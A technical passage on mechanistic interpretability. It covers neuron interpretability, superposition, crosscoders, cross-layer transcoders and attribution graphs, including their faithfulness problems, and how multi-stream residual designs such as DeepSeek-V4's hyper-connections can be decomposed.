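Cammarata's argument rests partly on a retrained InceptionV1, which had later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. In its last layer, 99% to 100% of the neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also easy to interpret. In small ones, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in large ones separate neurons responded to specific kinds. If lack of space forced unrelated concepts to share neurons, the small networks should have been the hardest to interpret.

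Cammarata explains most of the remaining cases by gradual growth. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who hadn't watched the neuron develop might conclude that it detects two unrelated things, so the 90% depends on judgement. Cammarata offers the figure as a rough indication, noting that it changes with how weak activations are treated and what counts as one thing.

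The companion paper gives firmer measurements on one model. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses expert MLPs as gpt-oss-120b does. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron, and gave it to a second model:

- From the description, the second model could tell whether the neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier.
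- Replacing a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description repaired 73% of the damage from removing it, on a scale where 100% is the most that could be repaired.

In Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what makes them fire. They translated neurons' output vectors into words with the Jacobian lens, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for questions about both password-cracking software and the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist, although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs.

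In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still serve different concepts in different texts, and the Jacobian lens may miss a concept that has no single-token name. Changing a fact usually required intervening on many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), by the same researchers, tested practical uses. Neurons picked by their descriptions and outputs steered models about as well as trained methods. They also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers.

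### Objections from other models and other texts

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The test measures how many neurons a model must keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the larger models have many more neurons. For the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, the published figure left out a shared expert that is always on. When that expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together.

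These results are consistent with the claim that each neuron has a describable job, but they mean that a complete account of one token in a large model would involve a very long list of jobs. The 286,000 neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model write to a stream with 5,376 dimensions, or about 53 neurons per dimension.

A second reply is that the results may depend on the texts used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that interpretability matters most where a model behaves unexpectedly, and proposes testing the descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), and patterns the model must learn within the prompt. A description that predicts a neuron well on ordinary documents may fail on these inputs.

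### What neurons can and cannot settle about the stream

The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemantic neurons and superposition are separate matters. The residual stream has no neurons, but it can still have superposition. If Cammarata's programme succeeded completely and every neuron stood for one distinct concept, that would almost guarantee superposition in the stream. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 neurons and a 768-dimensional stream, or 48 output vectors for each dimension, so the concepts' directions would have to overlap.

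Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also expects superposition in the stream but not among the neurons. The stream needs it much more. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that removing the interference through error correction would probably not be worthwhile.

If neurons are interpretable, an analyst can break each MLP's write to the stream into named terms without training a dictionary and with no remainder, unless the model normalises its layers' outputs. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which suggests that the stream drifts less than the lens comparisons implied. But attention heads also write to the stream, and the neuron results don't supply named parts for those writes. A head's value vectors have no privileged basis, because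 one can rotate them and undo the rotation in the output matrix.

Reading from the stream remains a problem even with perfect features on both sides. In the triangle, a neuron that writes d_1 has a virtual weight of −1/2 to a neuron that reads d_2, even if the two are unrelated. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) calls such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. To identify them, Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer transformer and scored each weight by how much it affected the output and whether the effect helped. Earlier work had found many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that never occurred together in millions of tokens. A large weight between two features is therefore weak evidence of a working connection until an analyst has checked that both are ever active at once. Dictionaries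 that span several layers have the same problem because their features also interact through the stream.

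## Features that span several layers

A sparse autoencoder describes the residual stream at one layer. But a feature written at one layer usually stays in the stream for many more, and later layers may strengthen it or move it to a different direction. If an analyst trains a separate autoencoder at each layer, the same feature can appear in all of them.

### One feature, several entries

Suppose a model has three layers and a two-dimensional stream that starts at zero. The first layer detects a feature and writes (1, 0). The feature can then do one of three things:

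- It persists. Later layers write nothing, and the skip connections carry it forward.
- It builds up. The second and third layers each add another (1, 0).
- It changes direction. The second layer reads (1, 0) and writes (−1, 1), which erases the feature from the old direction and puts it on a new one.

| Case | Stream after each layer | Entries in dictionaries of the stream | Entries in dictionaries of the layers' writes |
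|---|---|---|---|
| Persists | (1, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) | 3 | 1 |
| Builds up | (1, 0), (2, 0), (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Changes direction | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) | 3 | 2 |

Each row has only one feature, so the right count is always 1. If the feature persists, the extra entries wrongly suggest that the later layers computed something. If it builds up, they hide that three layers built one feature together. If it changes direction, an analyst who matches entries by direction would conclude that one feature disappeared and an unrelated one took its place.

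Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, give a larger hypothetical example. Two features are present for five layers, and the model combines them into a third that is present for the last three. Using a separate dictionary for each layer would produce 13 entries for these three features. The researchers also explain why several layers might build one feature together, which they call cross-layer superposition. A model may have more layers than a computation has steps, and the residual stream carries each layer's input past it to the next layer, so neighbouring layers can work almost in parallel.

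Even a feature that only has to persist may need repeated writes. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) notes that the residual stream's length grows exponentially with depth in many models. Normalisation divides the stream by its length, so an old write becomes weaker in the input to later layers unless some layer amplifies it.

### Crosscoders

Lindsey and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, proposed training one dictionary on all layers at once, which they call a crosscoder. With x_l for the stream at layer l, it computes

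f = ReLU(Σ_l E_l x_l + b)

x̂_l = D_l f + b'_l

Each feature has a single strength in f but a separate direction in each D_l. A crosscoder therefore treats a feature as the same across layers if it is active on the same inputs, even if its direction changes.

The researchers compared a crosscoder for an 18-layer model with 18 separate autoencoders. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a clearly lower loss, so the layers share a lot of structure. But at large budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much training compute to reach the same loss. Most features were strongest at one layer and faded on either side, often so gradually that they were present through most of the model. Their directions were much more stable across layers than expected by chance, but still drifted substantially, even where the features stayed strong.

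This drift can be consistent with Shone and Dunlap's finding that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, because later layers may still be able to read an old direction after the model has copied the feature to a new one. The crosscoder may also overestimate the drift, because training fits D_l to everything that tends to be in the stream when the feature is active, which can include consequences of the feature that later layers have added.

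Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, question whether standard crosscoders find cross-layer features. They trained crosscoders on eight layers of four language models, then hid one layer at a time and measured how much each feature's strength changed. The features wrote about equally to all eight layers, but their strengths depended on only about two. A persistent feature can be read from any one layer, so depending on few layers doesn't prove that a feature is local. However, the features that depended on few layers mostly responded to surface patterns such as digits, while those that depended on many responded to concepts such as US states.

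Their remedy makes the layers share weights and hides random layers during training. It roughly doubled the number of layers each feature depended on, as expected, since the training rewards that. Reconstruction error also fell by 25% to 50%, which is better evidence that the features had improved.

### Cross-layer transcoders

A crosscoder lists the features in the stream but doesn't show how the model computes one from another. A transcoder is a dictionary that predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) found that transcoders with an added skip connection offered a better trade-off than autoencoders between making features interpretable and preserving the model's predictions.

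Ameisen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, combined the two ideas in the cross-layer transcoder. Its features read from the stream at one layer and write to that layer's MLP output and all later ones:

a_l = JumpReLU(E_l x_l)

ŷ_l = Σ_(k ≤ l) D_(k→l) a_k

Here a_l holds the strengths of the features that read at layer l, and ŷ_l is the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. Training uses the same kind of objective as a sparse autoencoder, summed over all layers.

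One feature of this kind can cover any row of the table. The feature that changes direction would have output vectors of (1, 0) for the first layer, (−1, 1) for the second and zero for the third.

The method relies on the additive stream. A feature that reads at layer 3 can supply part of layer 10's write because that part simply joins the total. Its writes to the layers in between join the same total, so an analyst can add them up before a later feature reads them. If feature s reads at layer l_s and feature t at a later layer l_t, the weight between them along the skip connections is a single dot product:

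V_st = e_t · Σ_(l_s ≤ l < l_t) d_s,l

where d_s,l is the output vector of s for layer l, and e_t is the direction that t reads.

A cross-layer transcoder for a 36-layer model needs 666 output matrices, compared with 36 for a set of per-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a cross-layer transcoder with five million features for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip.

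### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues use the features to draw an attribution graph, which shows how the model reached its output on one prompt:

1. Run the model on the prompt and freeze its attention weights and normalisation divisors at their measured values.
2. Replace each MLP with the transcoder's features. At every layer and position, add an error node, a constant vector equal to the MLP's real write minus its reconstruction.
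3. Draw a node for each token embedding, active feature, error node and likely output token.
4. Draw an edge from node s to each later node t that it affects. For a feature, the edge's value is the strength of s times the weight from s to t, summed over all routes through skip connections and frozen attention heads.
5. Remove the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.

Freezing makes every step between two features linear, so a feature's incoming edges add up exactly to its input before the threshold. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already used per-layer transcoders to build graphs that are exactly linear for a given prompt.

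The toy model with the second MLP, from the discussion of path patching, is a small example. The embedding is (1, 0), and the head adds (0, 4) from an earlier token. The first MLP writes (2, 0) and the second writes (0, 2), so the logits are 3 for A and 6 for B.

Suppose the transcoder has one feature, which reads x1 + x2 before the first MLP and has a threshold of 3. Its input is 5, which is above the threshold, so its strength is also 5. Its output vectors are (0.36, 0) for the first MLP and (0, 0.4) for the second, so it writes (1.8, 0) and (0, 2). The second write is exact, and an error node supplies the (0.2, 0) missing from the first.

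| From | To the feature | To A's logit | To B's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token's embedding | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier token, through the head | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Feature | none | 1.8 | 2 |
| Error node at the first MLP | none | 0.2 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 6 |

Real graphs are much larger. About a hundred features are active at each position, and even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by about 20%.

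One of the clearer graphs came from Claude 3.5 Haiku, on the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Some features tracked the approximate size of the sum, while others computed its last digit from the last digits of 36 and 59. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the model's answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as expected if the size and the last digit are computed along separate paths, as in the graph.

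### How well the replacement matches the model

If a transcoder replaces the MLPs without error nodes or frozen attention, its errors can accumulate across layers. In an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues' largest cross-layer transcoder matched the original model's top token on about 50% of prompts. They used only prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for per-layer transcoders in Qwen3-0.6B, on prompts chosen for a study of memory in AI agents. Such figures depend heavily on how predictable the text is.

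With the error nodes added back, the replacement exactly reproduces the original output on the prompt it was built for, so agreement there is not evidence of quality. Researchers instead measure how much of the graph depends on errors. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the tokens rather than at error nodes. For A in the toy graph, it is 2.8 / 3 = 0.93. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged across nodes with more weight on the influential ones.

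*CLT-Forge* (2026), which provides open software for training cross-layer transcoders, reports both scores for two small models. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports them for the larger Qwen3-8B-Base.

| Model and prompts | Transcoder | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model, one prompt | Per-layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 18-layer research model, same prompt | Cross-layer | 0.61 | 0.80 |
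| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | Cross-layer | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 100 prompts | Cross-layer | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The models and prompts differ, so only the first two rows are directly comparable. Completeness can be high while replacement is much lower, because a path has to avoid errors at every step to count toward replacement. Zhuo and colleagues found that the errors are concentrated in the middle layers. With ten features per layer, the transcoder missed over 40% of the variance in layers 15 to 19 but less than 4% in the last layer. Letting all the layers share one budget of 360 features reduced the errors in those middle layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.

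On unusual prompts, error nodes can dominate the graph. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal of a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. In vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that replacing late MLPs with transcoders kept performance close to the original, but replacing every MLP for every patch lowered it.

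### Perturbation tests

A graph could reproduce the model's output by a different route than the model uses. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time from the real model on 20 prompts and measured the effects on later features. The graph's predicted influences had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects.

This test is fairly easy to pass because the researchers froze the attention patterns during the interventions, which made the direct effect of one feature on another almost bound to match the graph. The informative part was whether the graph also predicted the indirect effects. In many case studies, the researchers also had to push features well below zero to change the output, which suggests that the features capture only part of each mechanism.

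A stricter test compared how the real model and the error-corrected replacement responded to the same small change. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the mismatch then grew with every layer. The sizes of the responses diverged much more than their directions, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the cause is the frozen normalisation, which can't rescale the stream after a change. A graph therefore describes a feature's effects over the next few layers more reliably than its effects much later in the model.

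### Skipped steps

In the toy graph, the feature supports B directly. In the real model, the second MLP writes (0, 2) only because the first MLP wrote (2, 0). The graph has no edge for this dependence, yet it reconstructs the second MLP's output perfectly on this prompt.

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues (2026) showed that training can favour such shortcuts. They built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its inputs is true. The first layer computes the parts needed for the XORs, and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. It had learned a lookup table from the inputs to the final answer. Per-layer transcoders, which can't write to later layers,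 used the second layer as the network does.

This happens because training penalizes an extra write by an active feature less than a separate feature that does the same write. The usual penalty for an active feature depends on the length of all its output vectors joined into one. Four output vectors of length 1 have a joint length of 2, whereas the lengths for four separate features would add up to 4. Methods that fix the number of active features don't penalize extra writes at all.

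The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. Lange and colleagues also studied how Gemma 2 2B completes a phrase from the MIT software licence with "sell". Per-layer transcoders revealed features for lists of present-tense verbs, and these features also worked on an invented licence. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these features and made the completion look like pure memorisation. The researchers grant that the cross-layer graph could be the right one, since no one knows the model's procedure.

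Ameisen and colleagues had found a similar case themselves. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders showed a path through seven Copenhagen features in successive layers. The cross-layer graph collapsed this path into features at layer 1. Collapsing the path makes the graph easier to read, and a single missing feature is less likely to break the chain. But the per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph did not show.

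An intervention can test whether several layers build one feature in parallel or whether that description skips a step. If they do build it in parallel, blocking what an earlier layer passes to a later one should do little harm. If the later layer needs the earlier result, blocking it should make the computation fail, as it does for the second MLP in the toy model.

Lange and colleagues suggest penalizing each output vector separately, or letting features write only to nearby layers. A reader who tried separate penalties on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. In Zhuo and colleagues' transcoder, where all layers share one limit on active features, layer 16 had the most, at 14.4 per token, so the features had not all moved to the start. But layer 3 had 13.8, even though it is easy to reconstruct, and the last layer had only 0.9. This pattern is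 consistent with a mixture of useful sharing and features that write early to keep the active count low, but Zhuo and colleagues did not run the interventions that could distinguish the two.

Per-layer transcoders avoid this shortcut but have other faithfulness problems. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* and found that many features closely copy a single MLP neuron. In late layers, these copies often make up about half of all feature activations. The other features vary more between training runs, and their response to small changes doesn't match the MLP's.

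Shabalin and Piotrowski then kept only the most active neurons and trained a linear correction to their combined output. This preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, though it reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to which replacement best preserves the model's predictions. Transcoders did better on narrow concepts, such as particular two-word phrases, which single neurons almost never represented. A graph of neurons also cannot merge a feature that several layers build up.

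### Explaining where heads attend

Freezing attention patterns leaves out why a head attended to a particular position. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not how the model found that position. The same information is missing for the induction heads in the two-layer model.

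Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this step. Before the softmax, a head's score depends on the streams at two positions, the one that attends and the one it attends to. If both streams are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

score = Σ_i Σ_j f_i g_j (d_i^T W_Q^T W_K d_j) + terms for biases and errors

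Here f_i and d_i are the strengths and directions of features at the attending position, and g_j and d_j are those at the other position. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs, which the researchers rank by size.

For the second "Aunt", important pairs matched features for the names of aunts and uncles at both positions. When the researchers reduced those features at "Sally", only where the relevant heads compute their scores, the model suggested other aunts' names. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the other heads' attention, which suggests that those heads had been compensating.

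The method also explained a multiple-choice answer that the earlier graphs could not. Some heads attended to the correct option because it carried "correct answer" features, and moving those features to another option changed the model's choice. But error nodes hid part of how the model identified the correct option.

Kamath and colleagues also wanted to know which heads carried each edge, but cross-layer features made that impractical. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information crossing ten layers can pass through any one head or none at each layer, so there are about 138 billion possible routes. They therefore replaced the transcoders with a separate autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between neighbouring layers. Each autoencoder reads the real stream, so errors don't accumulate in the same way. However, effects through MLPs are no longer linear,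 and a persistent feature again needs a new node at each layer.

The pairs explain a head's raw scores but not how the softmax weighs positions against each other. There are also too many pairs to read them all. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (ICML 2026) looks for a few shared directions along which queries and keys match, and finds some for categories of words.

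### Replacing the stream in vision transformers

Kim, Kim and colleagues, in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (NeurIPS 2025), also built their graphs from the stream itself. An image can have hundreds of patches, so a graph with every head and every pair of patches would be too large to read. They trained an autoencoder on the stream at each layer, averaged each feature over all the patches, and used derivatives to estimate how features at one layer affect those at the next. People labelled about 6,600 of the features, which ranged from colours and edges in early layers to objects in later ones.

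To find a circuit, the method picks the features in the last layer that matter most for the predicted class, then the features in the previous layer that most affect those, and so on. The researchers tested circuits in three models on 1,500 images. Faithfulness is the share of the class's logit that remains when every feature outside the circuit is set to its median. They measured the causal effect by removing the circuit's features at one layer and checking how much the activations of the circuit's features in later layers fell.

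| Model | Faithfulness | Faithfulness of random circuits | Causal effect | Causal effect in random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 94.1% | 30.2% | 54.5% | 35.6% |
| DINOv2 | 85.1% | 27.5% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| CLIP | 82.3% | 27.0% | 53.8% | 31.1% |

The circuits account for most of the output, but the links between their features are much less certain. Removing random features already produces over half of the measured causal effect. The results also depend on correcting the noisy derivatives of vision transformers. Without this correction, faithfulness for the first model was 74.2%.

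Building these graphs from the residual stream keeps them small, but they don't show which head or MLP made a change. Averaging over positions suits images, where many patches carry similar features, but in text it would hide differences between positions, such as those in the Dallas question.

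## Models with several streams or attention over layers

The methods described so far assume that every layer reads from one running total and adds to it. Some of the largest open models of 2026 no longer work this way. The DeepSeek-V4 models widen the residual stream into parallel streams and mix them at every layer (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, uses a design called Attention Residuals, in which each layer reads a weighted selection of earlier outputs instead of accumulating every output uniformly (Kimi, 2026).

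Moonshot released the weights of a successor, K3.1 Pro, in November. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka compares the two models and finds that they differ mainly in how 24 of the 93 blocks attend to earlier tokens. Raschka mentions no change to Attention Residuals, so K3.1 Pro probably still uses them.

Other developers have made similar changes. Raschka also describes a GLM model with four streams, and *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions two more, from Tencent and Alibaba. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model from Yandex that uses Attention Residuals.

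| Model | Design |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Four streams with constrained mixing |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Four streams with constrained mixing |
| Hy4-preview (Tencent) | Four streams without mixing |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (Alibaba) | Four streams without mixing |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Attention Residuals |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B (Yandex) | Attention Residuals |

### Why designers left the plain sum

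A plain sum gives every write the same weight, so each write makes up a smaller share of the total as the stream grows with depth. The Kimi team call this dilution, according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). If 100 writes have the same length and are perpendicular to each other, their total is ten times as long as any one of them. After a layer scales the total to length 1, each write has a length of 0.1.

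A layer also can't read one earlier output separately from the rest of the sum. In *Multi-Head Attention Residuals*, Luo, Cai and Hu (2026) give the example of layer 30 needing to reuse layer 3's output, which is still in the sum but mixed with everything else.

DeepSeek widened the residual stream by adding extra streams so that the model could carry more information between layers. The layers themselves don't need to be larger, because each still reads and writes vectors of the ordinary width.

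Kaiming He and colleagues found in 2016 that learned weights on the skip connections made image networks train worse. Hyper-connections, the first version of the multi-stream design, had a related problem. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that training with them often became numerically unstable in models with many layers. Its remedy, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), limits how the streams can mix.

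Both designs seem to improve on the plain sum. Luo and colleagues compared models with about a billion parameters and measured a validation loss of 2.894 for a standard transformer, 2.807 with four hyper-connected streams and 2.759 with Attention Residuals. Raschka, citing Moonshot's technical report, says Attention Residuals add an overhead of about 4% in training and 2% in running the model.

### The hyper-connection update

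With n streams, the state at each token position is a matrix X with one row per stream. The update is

X_(l+1) = B_l X_l + C_l F_l(A_l X_l)

- A_l holds n read weights. The layer's input is the sum of the streams multiplied by these weights.
- C_l holds n write weights, which set how much of the layer's write goes to each stream.
- B_l is an n × n matrix that carries the streams forward and moves content between them.

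An ordinary residual stream is the case where n is 1 and all three weights are 1.

The model recalculates the weights at every position and layer, using all the streams at that point and a learned constant. The read weights lie between 0 and 1, and the write weights between 0 and 2. In mHC, B_l has no negative entries, and each of its rows and columns sums to 1. The product of two such matrices has the same properties, so repeated mixing can't make the streams grow.

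Let f_l be the vector that layer l writes. Substituting each step into the next gives

X_L = (B_(L−1) … B_0) X_0 + Σ_l (B_(L−1) … B_(l+1)) C_l f_l

Before the unembedding, the model has to combine the streams into one vector. Suppose it adds them with weights r_1 to r_n, which form the row vector r. The streams start as identical copies of the embedding e, and since the rows of each B add up to one, mixing leaves those copies unchanged. The combined vector is therefore

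r X_L = (Σ_i r_i) e + Σ_l s_l f_l, where s_l = r B_(L−1) … B_(l+1) C_l

Each s_l is a single number. If the analyst treats the weights as frozen coefficients, every layer's write reaches the output as the same vector multiplied by one number. Direct logit attribution then needs only one extra factor per layer, which also applies to each head and neuron in that layer:

attribution of layer l = s_l (u_t · G f_l / σ)

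The input x to a later layer k splits in the same way, with A_k in place of r and the product of mixing matrices stopping just before layer k. In path patching, an analyst can replace an earlier write w with w' by changing x to x + s(w' − w), where s is the coefficient for that pair of layers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 43 blocks, so it has 86 attention and MLP layers and 3,655 such pairs at each token position.

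The streams also share one vector space. Rotating only one would change every weighted sum that includes it, so an analyst would have to rotate them all together. A direction therefore has the same direct meaning in each stream, although the streams may be weighted differently.

### When the mixing cancels

Because the columns of B_l also add up to one, mixing moves content between streams without changing their total. If the model gives every stream equal weight at the end, r B_l equals r, so s_l doesn't depend on the mixing matrices. If the model averages the streams, s_l is the average of the layer's write weights.

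DeepSeek's procedure for computing B_l makes this slightly inexact. It rescales the columns and then the rows, 20 times over. Because it finishes with the rows, the columns add up to one only approximately.

The larger uncertainty is how the model combines its streams at the end. *DeepSeek-V4* defines mHC's updates but not this final step, so an analyst should check the weights in the released model before assuming that mixing cancels. The formula for s_l holds for any fixed weights, and if the final weights depend on the input, the analyst can freeze those too.

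The toy model shows the difference that the final weights make. Give it two streams, both starting at (1, 0):

1. The head writes (0, 4), with write weights of 2 for the first stream and 0 for the second. The streams become (1, 8) and (1, 0).
2. The MLP reads half of each stream, which gives (1, 4), and writes (2, 0) as before.
3. Meanwhile, each stream keeps 75% of its own content and takes 25% of the other's, which gives (1, 6) and (1, 2).
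4. The MLP's write goes only to the second stream, with a weight of 2. The final streams are (1, 6) and (5, 2).

| Component | Write | Contribution if the streams count equally | Contribution if they count 75% and 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Attention head | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | (0, 5) |
| MLP | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Total | | (3, 4) | (2, 5) |

With equal weights, the total is the same as in the original toy model, and it would stay the same if step 3 mixed the streams differently. With unequal weights, the head's contribution depends on how much the streams mix. Without mixing, it would have been (0, 6) instead of (0, 5).

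Mixing can change what later layers read even when it cancels from the direct effects. The weights also depend on what the layers write. For example, the MLP's write weight might be 2 only because the head wrote (0, 4), and would otherwise be 1. If the head's write is replaced only where the model calculates that weight, A's logit falls from 3 to 2 under equal weighting, although both components still write the same vectors. Freezing the weights leaves out this effect, just as freezing attention weights left out the first-layer head's effect on the induction head.

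### How DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses its streams

Zhao and colleagues measured these weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, on 512 text passages of 1,024 tokens. To summarise how widely a layer spreads its reads or writes, they turned the four weights into shares p_i and calculated an effective number of streams:

effective number = 1 / Σ_i p_i²

Two equal shares count as 2 streams, and shares of 70% and 30% count as 1.7. On average, a layer read from 2.0 streams and wrote to 1.8. Within a passage, a layer's most-used stream was usually the same for most tokens.

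But no single stream dominated the whole model. Streams 0 and 1 were the main source for 32 of the 44 layers in the first 22 blocks, and streams 2 and 3 were the main source for 36 of the 42 layers in the remaining 21 blocks. The streams held identical vectors at the start, but from the second block onwards their average cosine similarity was 0.40.

The researchers then changed the trained model's weights and measured its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) and its average score on six benchmarks.

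| Change to the model | Rise in perplexity | Change in average score, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only the three largest read weights | 2.4% | −0.38 |
| Keep only the three largest write weights | 2.7% | −0.05 |
| Keep only the two largest read weights | 12.1% | −2.92 |
| Keep only the two largest write weights | 14.0% | −6.59 |
| Stop mixing in blocks 22–42 | 1.9% | +0.04 |
| Stop mixing in blocks 0–21 | 41.4% | not reported |
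| Fix mixing in blocks 0–21 at its average | 0.2% | −0.25 |

Two streams can be too few even when the effective number is about two. When each layer could write to only two, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 96% to 58%. A stream with a small weight can matter if it carries something the others lack.

The mixing results are encouraging for interpretability. In the second half of the model, each stream behaves much like an ordinary residual stream, because almost everything a layer writes to it stays there. The mixing in the first half matters a great deal, but it hardly needs to vary from token to token. An analyst could therefore lose little by replacing those mixing matrices with constants, which would remove one set of input-dependent multipliers. Zhao and colleagues did not run the same test on the read and write weights, so the analyst may still have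 to take those from each prompt.

The 41% rise shows that this trained model depends on early mixing, but a model trained without mixing might learn to do without it. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues, 2026) reports that a four-stream search model scored 0.4410 with learned mixing and 0.4415 when retrained without it. That model averages its streams at the end, so mixing could matter only through what later layers read. The researchers also trained a version in which different streams served different search objectives, where the cancellation doesn't apply. It did no worse without mixing either, scoring 0.4529 with it and 0.4546 without.

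These models are much smaller than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the researchers started from an existing single-stream model. But they make the Tencent design, with four streams and no mixing, less surprising. A model without mixing is also easier to decompose, because each stream is a plain weighted sum of the layers' writes.

### Dominant and redundant streams

Smaller models trained from scratch with hyper-connections may use their streams differently. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov of models with 120 and 360 million parameters, where most of the reading, writing and interpretable features were concentrated in one stream. Giving the streams less similar starting conditions reduced this concentration. Studying only the main stream might be enough for such a model, but in DeepSeek-V4-Flash it would leave out streams that dominate at other depths.

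Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, tested the streams of a 781-million-parameter mHC model that they trained and released. Their procedure was:

1. Run the model normally and store its streams and mixing weights.
2. Run it again with the weights frozen, and set two of the four streams to zero at one layer.
3. Restore one of the two streams to its stored value and measure how much closer the predictions come to the original.

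They measured the difference between predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match. The table gives the share of the divergence removed by restoring each stream, averaged over layers.

| Streams removed | Recovery from restoring the first | Recovery from restoring the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.4% | 58.7% |
| 0 and 2 | 80.6% | 74.8% |
| 0 and 3 | 71.1% | 66.5% |
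| 1 and 2 | 58.5% | 81.1% |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6% | 82.4% |
| 2 and 3 | 72.8% | 71.5% |

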